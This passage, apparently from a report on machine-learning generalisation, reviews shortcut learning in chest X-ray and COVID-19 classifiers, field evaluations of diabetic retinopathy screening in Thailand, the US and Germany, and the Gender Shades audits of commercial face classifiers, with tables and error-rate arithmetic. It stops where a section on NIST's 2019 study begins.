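Mount Sinai's 34% pneumonia rate looks very high next to 1% elsewhere, and Zech and colleagues call it a point of concern. The labels may explain part of the difference. At NIH and Mount Sinai, software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, while curators at Indiana read the reports and labelled the images by hand. The Mount Sinai software was trained on only 405 hand-labelled reports, and it counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it as just a possibility.

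The patients also differed. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff bring to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana patients were outpatients. The researchers did not have enough detail to tell which of these differences the networks had used. They also had not set an analysis plan in advance, and they added the hospital-only rule after outside reviewers had seen the work.

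These limits matter less for the hospital-only rule than for the performance drop at Indiana. The rule works just as well if the hospitals differ in labelling rather than in their patients' health, because a network learns whatever predicts the label. But the size of the drop is hard to interpret because the labels, the patients and the machines all changed at once.

Zech and colleagues also describe a shortcut that an external test could miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many NIH X-rays with that diagnosis show the tube. A network might learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapsed lung. It could then do well at any hospital that treats the condition this way, but fail to detect it in new emergency department patients who have no tube yet.

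### COVID-19 classifiers

In 2020 many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported very high accuracy. Images of COVID-19 were scarce, so developers often took the positive cases from one collection and the negative cases from another. If this split is complete, a network can reach an AUC of 1 by identifying only the source of each image. Joseph Janizek, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, called this "worst-case confounding" in a news item from the university's computer science department, the Allen School (2021).

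In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) built a network typical of published COVID-19 detectors and tested it on new data. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they made and audited hundreds of variants, because chance in training can change what a network learns. The systems looked accurate but failed at new hospitals, and explanation methods indicated that they relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good result on external data does not rule out shortcuts, the same problem that arose with chest tubes.

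The clearest numbers come from Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia and cropped the X-rays to the lungs, which removed most of the lettering in the corners.

| Source of the COVID-19 images | Source of the other pneumonia images | AUC on the same sources | AUC on new sources |
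| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hospital in Germany | NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| The Valencia region of Spain | The Valencia region of Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

An AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing. It means that in most pairs of one patient with COVID-19 and one without, drawn from the new sources, the first network gave the higher COVID-19 score to the patient without it. If the network had only been weak at detecting the disease, its AUC would have been near 0.5, so it had probably learned features of its training sources that happened to be associated with the opposite label in the new ones. Taking both classes from one health system seems to have helped, although the two networks also differed in the rest of their training data, and an AUC of 0.63 is still poor.

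The data in some of the earlier studies allowed an even cruder shortcut. The COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average, but the comparison images were of children aged one to five. Ben Ahmed and colleagues point out that a network could do well on such data by judging the size of the rib cage.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to check a medical dataset for shortcuts before training a network on it. The method uses "detective" networks that each respond to a single property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive cases from the negative ones, the dataset contains a shortcut. The detectives found shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can find only the shortcuts that someone has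 anticipated and built a detective for.

### The hospital or the machine

Several things usually change together from one hospital to another. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, separated some of them using COVID-19 X-rays from two Spanish hospitals. They trained a network on 300 images from one hospital and one model of Fujifilm machine, then measured how far its AUC fell elsewhere.

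| Test images | Loss of AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Second hospital, same model of machine | 0.098 |
| Second hospital, machine with different image processing | 0.189 |
| Second hospital, machine with different processing and a different detector response | 0.335 |

The detector response is the rule that turns the amount of radiation into a pixel value. It was logarithmic on the first two machines and linear on the third, where the network did no better than chance. In this study the machine mattered more than the hospital, which fits what Zech and colleagues saw in Mount Sinai's two departments. But each test set had only 94 images, and a network trained on 300 images may be unusually fragile.

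### Race

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) reported that networks can also recognize a patient's racial identity from medical images. The journal version appeared in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author.

As with the hospital, a network's ability to recognize race does not prove that a disease detector uses it. The risk arises when a disease, or its label, is more common in one racial group in the training data, because race then helps predict the label. Leaving race out of the patient records does not prevent this, since the network can get it from the pixels. Testing at another hospital may not reveal the problem if that hospital's data contain the same link between race and the label.

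### Training on more hospitals

The obvious remedy is to train on images from more hospitals, but the evidence for it is mixed. The internal score of Zech and colleagues' joint network was misleading, but the network still had the best result at Indiana, 0.815 compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the single-hospital networks. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gain is uncertain. When pneumonia was made equally common at both training hospitals, recognizing the hospital no longer helped predict the disease, and the internal score fell close to the external one. But this balanced network scored only 0.732 at Indiana, perhaps because it had far fewer cases to learn from.

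The Spanish team found that adding images from a second hospital with the same machine did not significantly change the internal test results. When they added images from another manufacturer's machine, the AUC fell by up to 0.08, and heatmaps showed the network responding to areas outside the lungs. The added variety in that dataset had apparently given the network more irrelevant differences to learn.

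Larger training collections do not guarantee that a model will work well on outside data either. *DINO-MX* (Gokmen and Bumgardner, 2025) cites ICOVAI, a system for reading CT scans of COVID-19 patients that had trained on data from many centres. Its Dice score for outlining infected areas fell from 0.76 on the internal test to 0.59 on an external one. (The Dice score measures the overlap between two outlines, where 1 is a perfect match.) It scored 0.97 on both tests for outlining the lungs, so the drop was in the harder task that doctors needed help with.

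Adapting a network to each new hospital looks more promising. Ben Ahmed and colleagues gave their failed COVID-19 network 80 images of each class from sources outside its training data, and its accuracy on those sources improved. The heatmaps were inconclusive, so they could not tell whether the network had learned signs of the disease or just new shortcuts.

### Editing X-rays to expose shortcuts

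One way to find out what a network uses is to change one thing in an image and see whether the prediction changes. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that adds a disease to a real X-ray. A user types a phrase such as "right upper lobe mass", and an image generator adds the mass while leaving most of the anatomy unchanged. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic.

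The team added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and ran four existing models on the altered images. Two were foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. In all four models, adding one finding changed the predictions for the others, usually upwards, even though fluid in the lungs, for example, should not make a hernia more likely. Sick patients often have several findings at once, so the findings are correlated in the training data, and the models had apparently learned to recognize sick people in general.

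The test requires edits that change only what was requested, but an enlarged heart appeared in at least a third of the images where none was requested, and in 92% of those with added fluid. Some of the extra predictions may therefore have been right.

Cooke and colleagues then trained a network on real and edited X-rays together. They report that its AUC rose by 3 to 19% on internal tests and 1 to 11% on external tests for five of the six findings. Models trained on much larger collections still did better on external data. The network also tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present, because every edited image contained only one added finding. The method targets links between diseases, so it does not remove the traces of the hospital that Zech and colleagues worried about.

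### Heatmaps as a warning

Many medical systems show a saliency map next to each prediction, a heatmap of the image areas that contributed most to it. If the map highlights the wrong place, the doctor is supposed to distrust the prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this idea with a CNN and a transformer in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained both models on NIH X-rays and checked more than 300,000 decisions by each, across NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

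For each map they calculated

enrichment = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

A value of 1 means that the heat is spread evenly, and higher values mean that it is concentrated on the chest. They then asked how well this number separates correct alarms from false ones, and compared it with the network's confidence, measured by how far the output was above the alarm threshold. The AUCs for the CNN were:

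| Hospital | Enrichment | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps were useless at two of the three sites and worse than the network's confidence alone at all three. Combining maps with confidence did not help. Adding enrichment to a warning system calibrated at NIH made it slightly worse in Hanoi, because concentrated maps had accompanied false alarms at NIH but accompanied correct ones in Hanoi. The maps probably failed because a network that wrongly detects a disease is usually responding to something in the chest, so its map looks just as plausible as a correct one.

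Heatmaps can still help researchers find a crude shortcut, as they did with Mount Sinai's and NIH's metal tokens. Chapagai and colleagues tested only one way of summarizing a map and did not study how radiologists would use the maps.

Their results on accuracy are more encouraging, except that the alarm thresholds did not transfer. The CNN's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because five radiologists had agreed on the labels there. But for fluid in the lungs, the threshold chosen at NIH caught 42% of cases at NIH and only 0.8% at Stanford, or one patient in 121. The network still ranked the Stanford patients well, with an AUC of 0.83, but nearly all the sick ones scored below the threshold. A hospital can fix this by choosing a new threshold on a sample of its own labelled X-rays, but it has to know that the old one fails,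 which the AUC does not show.

### Medical foundation models

*Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the common hope that foundation models will work better across hospitals and scanners because their training data are so varied. The largest test so far uses three-dimensional scans instead of X-rays. In *nnFoundation*, Ulrich Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 datasets. They adapted the models to particular tasks on one dataset and tested them on another, with different hospitals, scanners and patients. The table gives average Dice scores, out of 100, over seven such transfers.

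| Model | Same dataset | New dataset | Share retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nnFoundation, CNN version | 84.4 | 74.9 | 88.8% |
| Merlin, an earlier foundation model | 81.4 | 70.5 | 86.7% |
| CURIA, an earlier foundation model | 71.7 | 62.7 | 87.5% |
| Network trained from scratch | about 80 | 70.4 | 87.4% |

The new model is a useful 4.5 points better on unfamiliar data, but it loses almost the same share of its performance there as a network trained from scratch. This resembles ImageNet classifiers before CLIP, when the dependable way to do better on new pictures was to be more accurate in general. Merlin and CURIA retained little or no more of their performance than the network trained from scratch.

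Outside partners also adapted the nnFoundation models to their own data and generally got better results than by training from scratch, especially when they had few labelled scans. This supports using the models as a starting point for local training, but not using them unchanged at a new hospital.

Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging*, conclude that disease classification performance often drops significantly on external data. Niu and colleagues add that higher overall accuracy can come with larger differences between patient groups. Nearly all of this evidence comes from stored images. The nnFoundation team calls testing on new patients in working clinics a crucial next step. Only such tests can reveal workflow failures, such as when staff cannot take images good enough for the network to read.

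## Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's detector of diabetic eye disease was one of the first medical neural networks that researchers studied in ordinary clinics. It had scored very well on stored photographs, and its diagnoses were mostly right in Thailand too. But it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs that nurses took there, and the clinics had no good way to handle patients without a result.

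Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness if nobody catches it early, so most guidelines recommend yearly screening for people with diabetes. In many programmes a nurse photographs the retina and a specialist elsewhere reads the picture.

### The 2016 validation

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a CNN to detect "referable" disease, which means at least moderate retinopathy or signs of swelling near the centre of the retina. They used 128,175 photographs from American screening sites and three Indian eye hospitals. Each photograph received three to seven grades from a panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees. The network started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the final system averaged the outputs of ten networks.

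Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly identifies as healthy. Lowering the threshold for flagging a case raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The team chose two thresholds on the development data and compared the results with the majority decision of seven or eight ophthalmologists.

| Test photographs | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
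| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American screening sites | High specificity | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| American screening sites | High sensitivity | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Three French hospitals | High specificity | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Three French hospitals | High sensitivity | 96.1% | 93.9% |

The American photographs came from the screening network that had supplied part of the training data, while the French ones were an external test. The AUC was 0.991 on the American set and 0.990 on the French set, so there was no sign of the drop that occurred when Zech's pneumonia detector was tested at new hospitals.

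These scores cover only photographs that the ophthalmologists considered good enough to grade. They made up 88% of the American set and all but three of the 1,748 French photographs. The French test showed that the network worked on patients in another country, but the French set contained almost no bad photographs.

Deep learning also performed well on stored photographs from Thailand. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 gradable images from the national screening programme. The algorithm detected 97% of cases of referable retinopathy, and the human graders detected 74%. The algorithm's specificity was slightly lower, at 96% against 98%.

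### Eleven clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses usually emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and answers typically came one to two weeks later. Google's network could in principle return a result within ten minutes.

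*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses used the network. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces to watch eye screenings and interview staff. A separate study measured the network's accuracy at the same time.

The developers had designed the software to reject photographs below a certain quality, to avoid unreliable diagnoses. It rejected more than a fifth of the clinics' photographs. *Instant automatic diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2019) reports that ophthalmologists judged about 10% of photographs ungradable in a French network of 40 screening centres. The software's rate may have been higher partly because its standard was stricter, rather than because the photographs were worse.

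Nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour, which left some pictures blurred or partly dark. MIT Technology Review also cites the network's training on high-quality scans. The 2016 data cast some doubt on that explanation, because a quarter of the development photographs that graders checked for quality were not fully gradable. But Google may have trained the version used in Thailand on other data.

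The internet connection also delayed screening because the software ran on remote servers. Each photograph took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse told the researchers that her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a day, with people waiting since six in the morning.

Under the original rules, a patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were especially frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected photograph, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral could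 cause hardship.

The team then changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel, as Beede explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020).

The network also helped. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Other nurses had hoped to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings. *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* therefore goes too far in concluding that the tool reduced the quality of care. Observations and interviews can reveal delays and needless referrals, but they cannot show whether patients were worse off overall than under the earlier system, which took weeks to return results.

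### Wrong diagnoses and missing ones

A wrong diagnosis is a mistake by the network. A rejection may be the right output, because a blur can hide the part of the retina where the damage would be. The failure then lies in what happens next, if the clinic cannot take a better picture or the patient cannot make the trip. Sensitivity and specificity do not capture this when researchers calculate them only on gradable photographs. (Some classifiers also decline to answer when their confidence is low, which is a different test from checking the picture's quality.)

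Accepting more poor photographs gives more people a result, but more of the results are wrong. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients and 200 of the photographs are poor. Referable disease affects 10% of patients, both among those with good photographs and among those with poor ones. The network's sensitivity and specificity are both 95% on good photographs, but on poor ones its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 80%. Everyone with a positive result goes to the specialist, but patients whose photographs are rejected may not.

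| What happens to the 200 poor photographs | Patients referred | Healthy patients referred | Sick patients found if all go | Sick patients found if half of those without a result go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network grades them | 162 | 72 | 90 | 90 |
| The network rejects them and the clinic refers all 200 patients | 312 | 216 | 96 | 86 |
| A specialist reads them remotely and can grade 120 correctly | 204 | 108 | 96 | 92 |

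Rejecting the poor photographs finds more disease than grading them only if more than 70% of the rejected patients go to the specialist, because the network would have caught 70% of the sick ones. Rejection also triples the number of healthy people who go to the specialist. The rule in the last row resembles the one that Beede's team introduced. It does better than automatic referral where many patients cannot travel, but it uses more of the specialists' time, which the network was supposed to save.

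A device that never rejects a picture can also be dangerous. *Applying an AI Decision Support Device During Cervical Cancer Screening* describes a device used in Bangladesh and Uganda that always returned red (investigate further) or green (no anomalies). Experts later rejected 38 of 285 sampled pictures as too poor in quality or badly framed. The device had marked 18 of those green, so health workers had no warning that the pictures were unusable.

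Another option is to build a network for the photographs that clinics can take. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* did this with pictures of 16,247 eyes that field workers at 20 Indian sites had photographed with handheld cameras. The network reached a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 96.0%. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the network still needs to be tested on pictures from another source.

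### The later Thai study

The accuracy results came two years after the field study. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The network gave its result during the visit, and a regional retina specialist checked every image as a safeguard. The study compared the network's results and the regional specialists' readings with a separate specialist panel's judgments about vision-threatening disease.

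| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Regional retina specialists | 84.8% | 95.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, which is good evidence that the network was at least as accurate as the specialists on photographs taken in working clinics.

The study provides weaker evidence about the problems that Beede's team found. Recruitment ran from December 2018 to March 2020 and ended before the field study appeared, so this study did not test a system redesigned in response to the fieldwork. It was probably the same accuracy study that the fieldwork accompanied. The sites referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines referrals for disease, ungradable photographs and poor eyesight, so it does not show how many people had to travel only because of a bad photograph.

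In a commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) call the expected benefits, such as patients being more likely to follow up on an immediate referral, "implied but unproven". They also point out that Thailand's usual graders are not retina specialists, so a programme that paired the network with them might perform differently. Slow connections and camera problems still had no validated solution. Finding more disease helps only if the health system has enough specialists to treat it.

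### The trial behind IDx-DR

In the United States, a similar system had to pass a test in primary care before it went on sale. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision. Abràmoff headed the company that developed the system.

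The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Existing staff photographed the participants' eyes after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, which an independent reading centre graded. The company had to lock the software and set its targets before the trial began.

| Measure | Target | Result | 95% interval |
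| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues expected sensitivity to be lower in the trial because the reference pictures covered more than twice as much of the retina as the system's own, and because clinic staff took poorer photographs than professionals would have.

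In the trial, the system returned a diagnosis for 96.1% of the participants whom the reading centre could grade (819 of 852). Ten of the other 33 had the disease. If nobody had followed up those ten, the system would have detected 173 of the 208 participants with the disease, or 83%.

Reaching 96.1% required retries and, for some participants, drops to widen the pupil. The software checked the photographs within seconds and indicated whether the problem was the framing or the image quality, so the operator could try again while the patient was still there. Only 64.7% of participants succeeded at the first attempt, and about a fifth needed three retries. If retries failed, the software recommended the drops, which 23.6% of participants needed.

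### The same system without retries

A German study shows how much those retries and drops may have mattered. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) used the system on 875 patients at a diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. They did not use drops, and staff could not retake photographs that the software had rejected.

Only 63.4% of patients got a diagnosis. Staff could not photograph 10.5%, and the software rejected the pictures of the remaining 26.1%. The German success rate is close to the American rate at the first attempt, though hospital patients may also be harder to photograph than people in primary care.

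Most of the rejections seem to have been justified. Ophthalmologists who reviewed the same images disagreed with about one in six rejections (5.1% of all cases). The system's diagnoses were less precise. They matched a full eye examination in 54.2% of the patients who had one, overstated the severity in 41.0% and understated it in 4.8%. Overstating is the safer error, but it leads to more needless referrals.

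The patients without a result were older on average than the others and had smaller pupils, and cataracts often made the photographs unusable. Among 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, staff failed to get a full set of photographs for 37%. A screening programme that leaves these people out of its accuracy figures may be missing many of the patients who most need treatment.

Practice helped at least one medical student take photographs that the software could analyse. The share it could not analyse fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months during the pandemic.

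### Monitoring and patient outcomes

Both systems are now used well beyond their first trials. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites a report by the maker of IDx-DR that more than 1,000 clinics use it, and notes that the manufacturer, rather than the clinician, accepts liability by contract. Google announced in 2024 that its model had supported more than 600,000 screenings and that it was licensing the model to partners in India and Thailand. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) evaluated a newer system, AEYE-DS, in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients, although staff from its maker took part in the research.

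A trial before release tests one version of the software, used by particular staff. The German results suggest that a clinic should also track how many patients get no result, by site, camera and operator. This number is much easier to monitor than sensitivity because nobody has to establish who has the disease. A sudden rise could point to a broken lamp, a new member of staff or a software update that changed the quality threshold. To check the diagnoses, specialists still have to examine a sample of patients, including some whom the network cleared.

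Accurate screening also doesn't guarantee better health. In 2020, MIT Technology Review reported that American and European rules for medical AI focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require a tool to improve patients' health. The Thai, American and German studies all measured how well the software identified disease. To find out whether it prevents blindness, researchers would need to randomly assign patients or clinics to screening with or without it, then compare how many people get treatment in time and how many lose their sight.

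Breast screening raises the same question. DeepLearning.AI's *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* summarizes two studies of Google's breast cancer model, one on stored mammograms and a later one with follow-up after three months. In both, the model caught a larger share of cancers than the first human reader, with slightly lower but statistically equivalent specificity. Three months is a short time to discover a cancer that both the model and the radiologists missed, and catching more cancers does not by itself show that fewer women die of the disease.

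## Face classifiers and the Gender Shades audit

Eye-screening software failed to give a result most often for particular patients, such as older people with small pupils. Commercial face-analysis software also worked much worse for some people than for others, but its makers published no figures that would have shown customers the difference.

In 2015, Google Photos, an app that labels pictures automatically, tagged photographs of two Black people as "gorillas", and Google apologized. The incident showed that such mistakes happened, but finding out how often, and whether other companies' software had similar problems, required a test with enough faces from every group. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, built one and used it to audit three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph.

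### A test set of parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru grouped faces by skin type instead of race because people who identify as Black in the United States have many different skin tones, and because racial categories vary between countries and change over time. Skin type also affects the photograph, since default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin.

Buolamwini and Gebru used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin and estimate the risk of skin cancer. It runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. They called types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker". Using two broad groups made small labelling errors less important, since nobody can measure skin type exactly from a photograph. The scale is coarse for darker skin, because three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white.

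"Gender Shades" first labelled the people in two existing test sets by skin type. In IJB-A, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released in 2015, 79.6% of people had lighter skin, although its makers had aimed for geographic diversity. In Adience, a gender classification benchmark, the share was 86.2%. Dataset bias was already a familiar problem, but few researchers had broken down face datasets by skin type and gender together.

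| Test set | People | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | 1,270 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The new test set, in the last row, consists of official portraits of members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Buolamwini and Gebru chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the skin-type scale. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The gender labels came from names, titles such as "Ms" and the photographs. The only labels were "female" and "male", as in the products, which leaves out many transgender and non-binary people.

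### Error rates for four groups

The audit took place in April and May 2017 and covered products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. None of the companies gave accuracy figures for existing gender benchmarks in its documentation.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
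| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Error rates near 35% are very poor, given that a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. They are also far too high to be due to chance, since the test set has about 271 darker-skinned women, which gives IBM's figure a standard error of about three percentage points.

IBM's overall error is the average of its four group errors, weighted by the size of each group:

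0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 ≈ 12.1%

With the proportions of IJB-A, the same four error rates give

0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3 ≈ 5.1%

A company that tested its product on people in those proportions would see an accuracy of about 95%, even though the product got more than a third of darker-skinned women wrong. For Microsoft's product the same calculation gives an error of 2.2%. (The published figures for Face++ don't quite fit together. Its four group errors average 9.2%, not 10.0%, so at least one of them is probably slightly off.)

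Breaking the results down only by gender or only by skin type would also have hidden much of the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people. Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men, so dark skin alone cannot explain its failures.

The African portraits in the set generally had lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, which might have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, since its 437 portraits had consistent lighting and poses and showed people of many skin types. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women in these portraits, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The other two products misclassified 33.1% and 36.0% of them. Only about 27 of the portraits show lighter-skinned women, so Microsoft's perfect score on that group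 is weak evidence of its accuracy on them. But the error rate for darker-skinned women remained high in good photographs, which is strong evidence that image quality was not the main cause.

The audit could not establish the main cause because the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender, such as hairstyles, that were rare in that data.

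### The follow-up audit

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press named them. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition firm. The table gives the difference in error rate between each product's worst and best group, in percentage points.

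| Product | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

All three original companies had released new versions, and accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women. Overall accuracy also improved, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by making their products worse for everyone else. Amazon's product made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, nearly as high an error rate as IBM's and Face++'s products had for that group in 2017.

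IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only predictions made with more than 99% confidence, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every prediction, as a customer who ignores the confidence scores would.

Raji and Buolamwini argue that publicly naming companies pushed them to act. The timing supports this, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had measured their products in 2017, and those products may also have improved from an even lower starting point. The three original companies could also have tuned their products to the kind of portrait used in the audit. They did not have the test set, but the 2018 paper contained enough detail to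 rebuild it.

The quick improvement shows that the differences were not an unavoidable result of photographing dark skin. Microsoft achieved it by balancing its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). But collecting more varied faces can raise a problem of consent. IBM built a large dataset for this purpose from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to help develop face recognition.

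### Amazon's objections

Amazon was selling Rekognition to police at the time, and it rejected the findings. Matt Wood, its head of artificial intelligence for cloud services, objected in *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition* (2019) that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which describes a face, and drawn conclusions about facial recognition, which identifies a person. He also told FedScoop that they had used an outdated version. WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias* reports that Amazon had analyzed an updated version itself, with "zero false positive matches".

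Buolamwini replied that she had sent Amazon preliminary results seven months earlier and heard nothing back. SBS's *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased* reports that she and her co-author tested the product again a couple of months after that letter and found no improvement. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reports that about 45 researchers then signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police.

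Wood's main point is correct, because an error in guessing gender does not prove that the same company's software will confuse two people. But that is no defense of the gender classifier, which Amazon also sold. When a seller tests its own product and reports no false matches, the result is hard to interpret without knowing whose faces the test included and how strict the settings were. In June 2020, during the protests against racism in the United States, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year. IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law.

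### How face matching works

Recognition software turns each photograph into an embedding, as CLIP does. It then calculates a similarity score from two embeddings and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold t. The network usually has not seen either person in training. Two kinds of error are possible:

false match rate = share of pairs of different people that score t or more

false non-match rate = share of pairs of the same person that score below t

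Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches. When a phone unlocks by face recognition, a false non-match is a nuisance that a second attempt usually fixes, while a false match lets a stranger unlock it.

Police and shops more often compare one photograph with a whole collection, called a gallery. If the gallery holds N other people and each comparison has the same independent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is

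1 − (1 − false match rate)^N ≈ N × false match rate

The chance of a false alarm in a search is approximately the false match rate multiplied by the number of people in the gallery, as long as the result is small. Even a false match rate of one in a million gives a false alarm in almost 10% of searches of a gallery of 100,000 people.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides updated in December 2025, uses this formula to show how differences in false match rates between groups affect searches. Suppose a gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between a woman and a man. The software then raises a false alarm in 18% of searches for women who are not in the gallery, but in only 0.8% of searches for such men, even though the gallery contains four times as many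 men. The formula does not fit every product, because some products search a gallery without comparing the photograph with each entry separately.

### NIST's 2019 study

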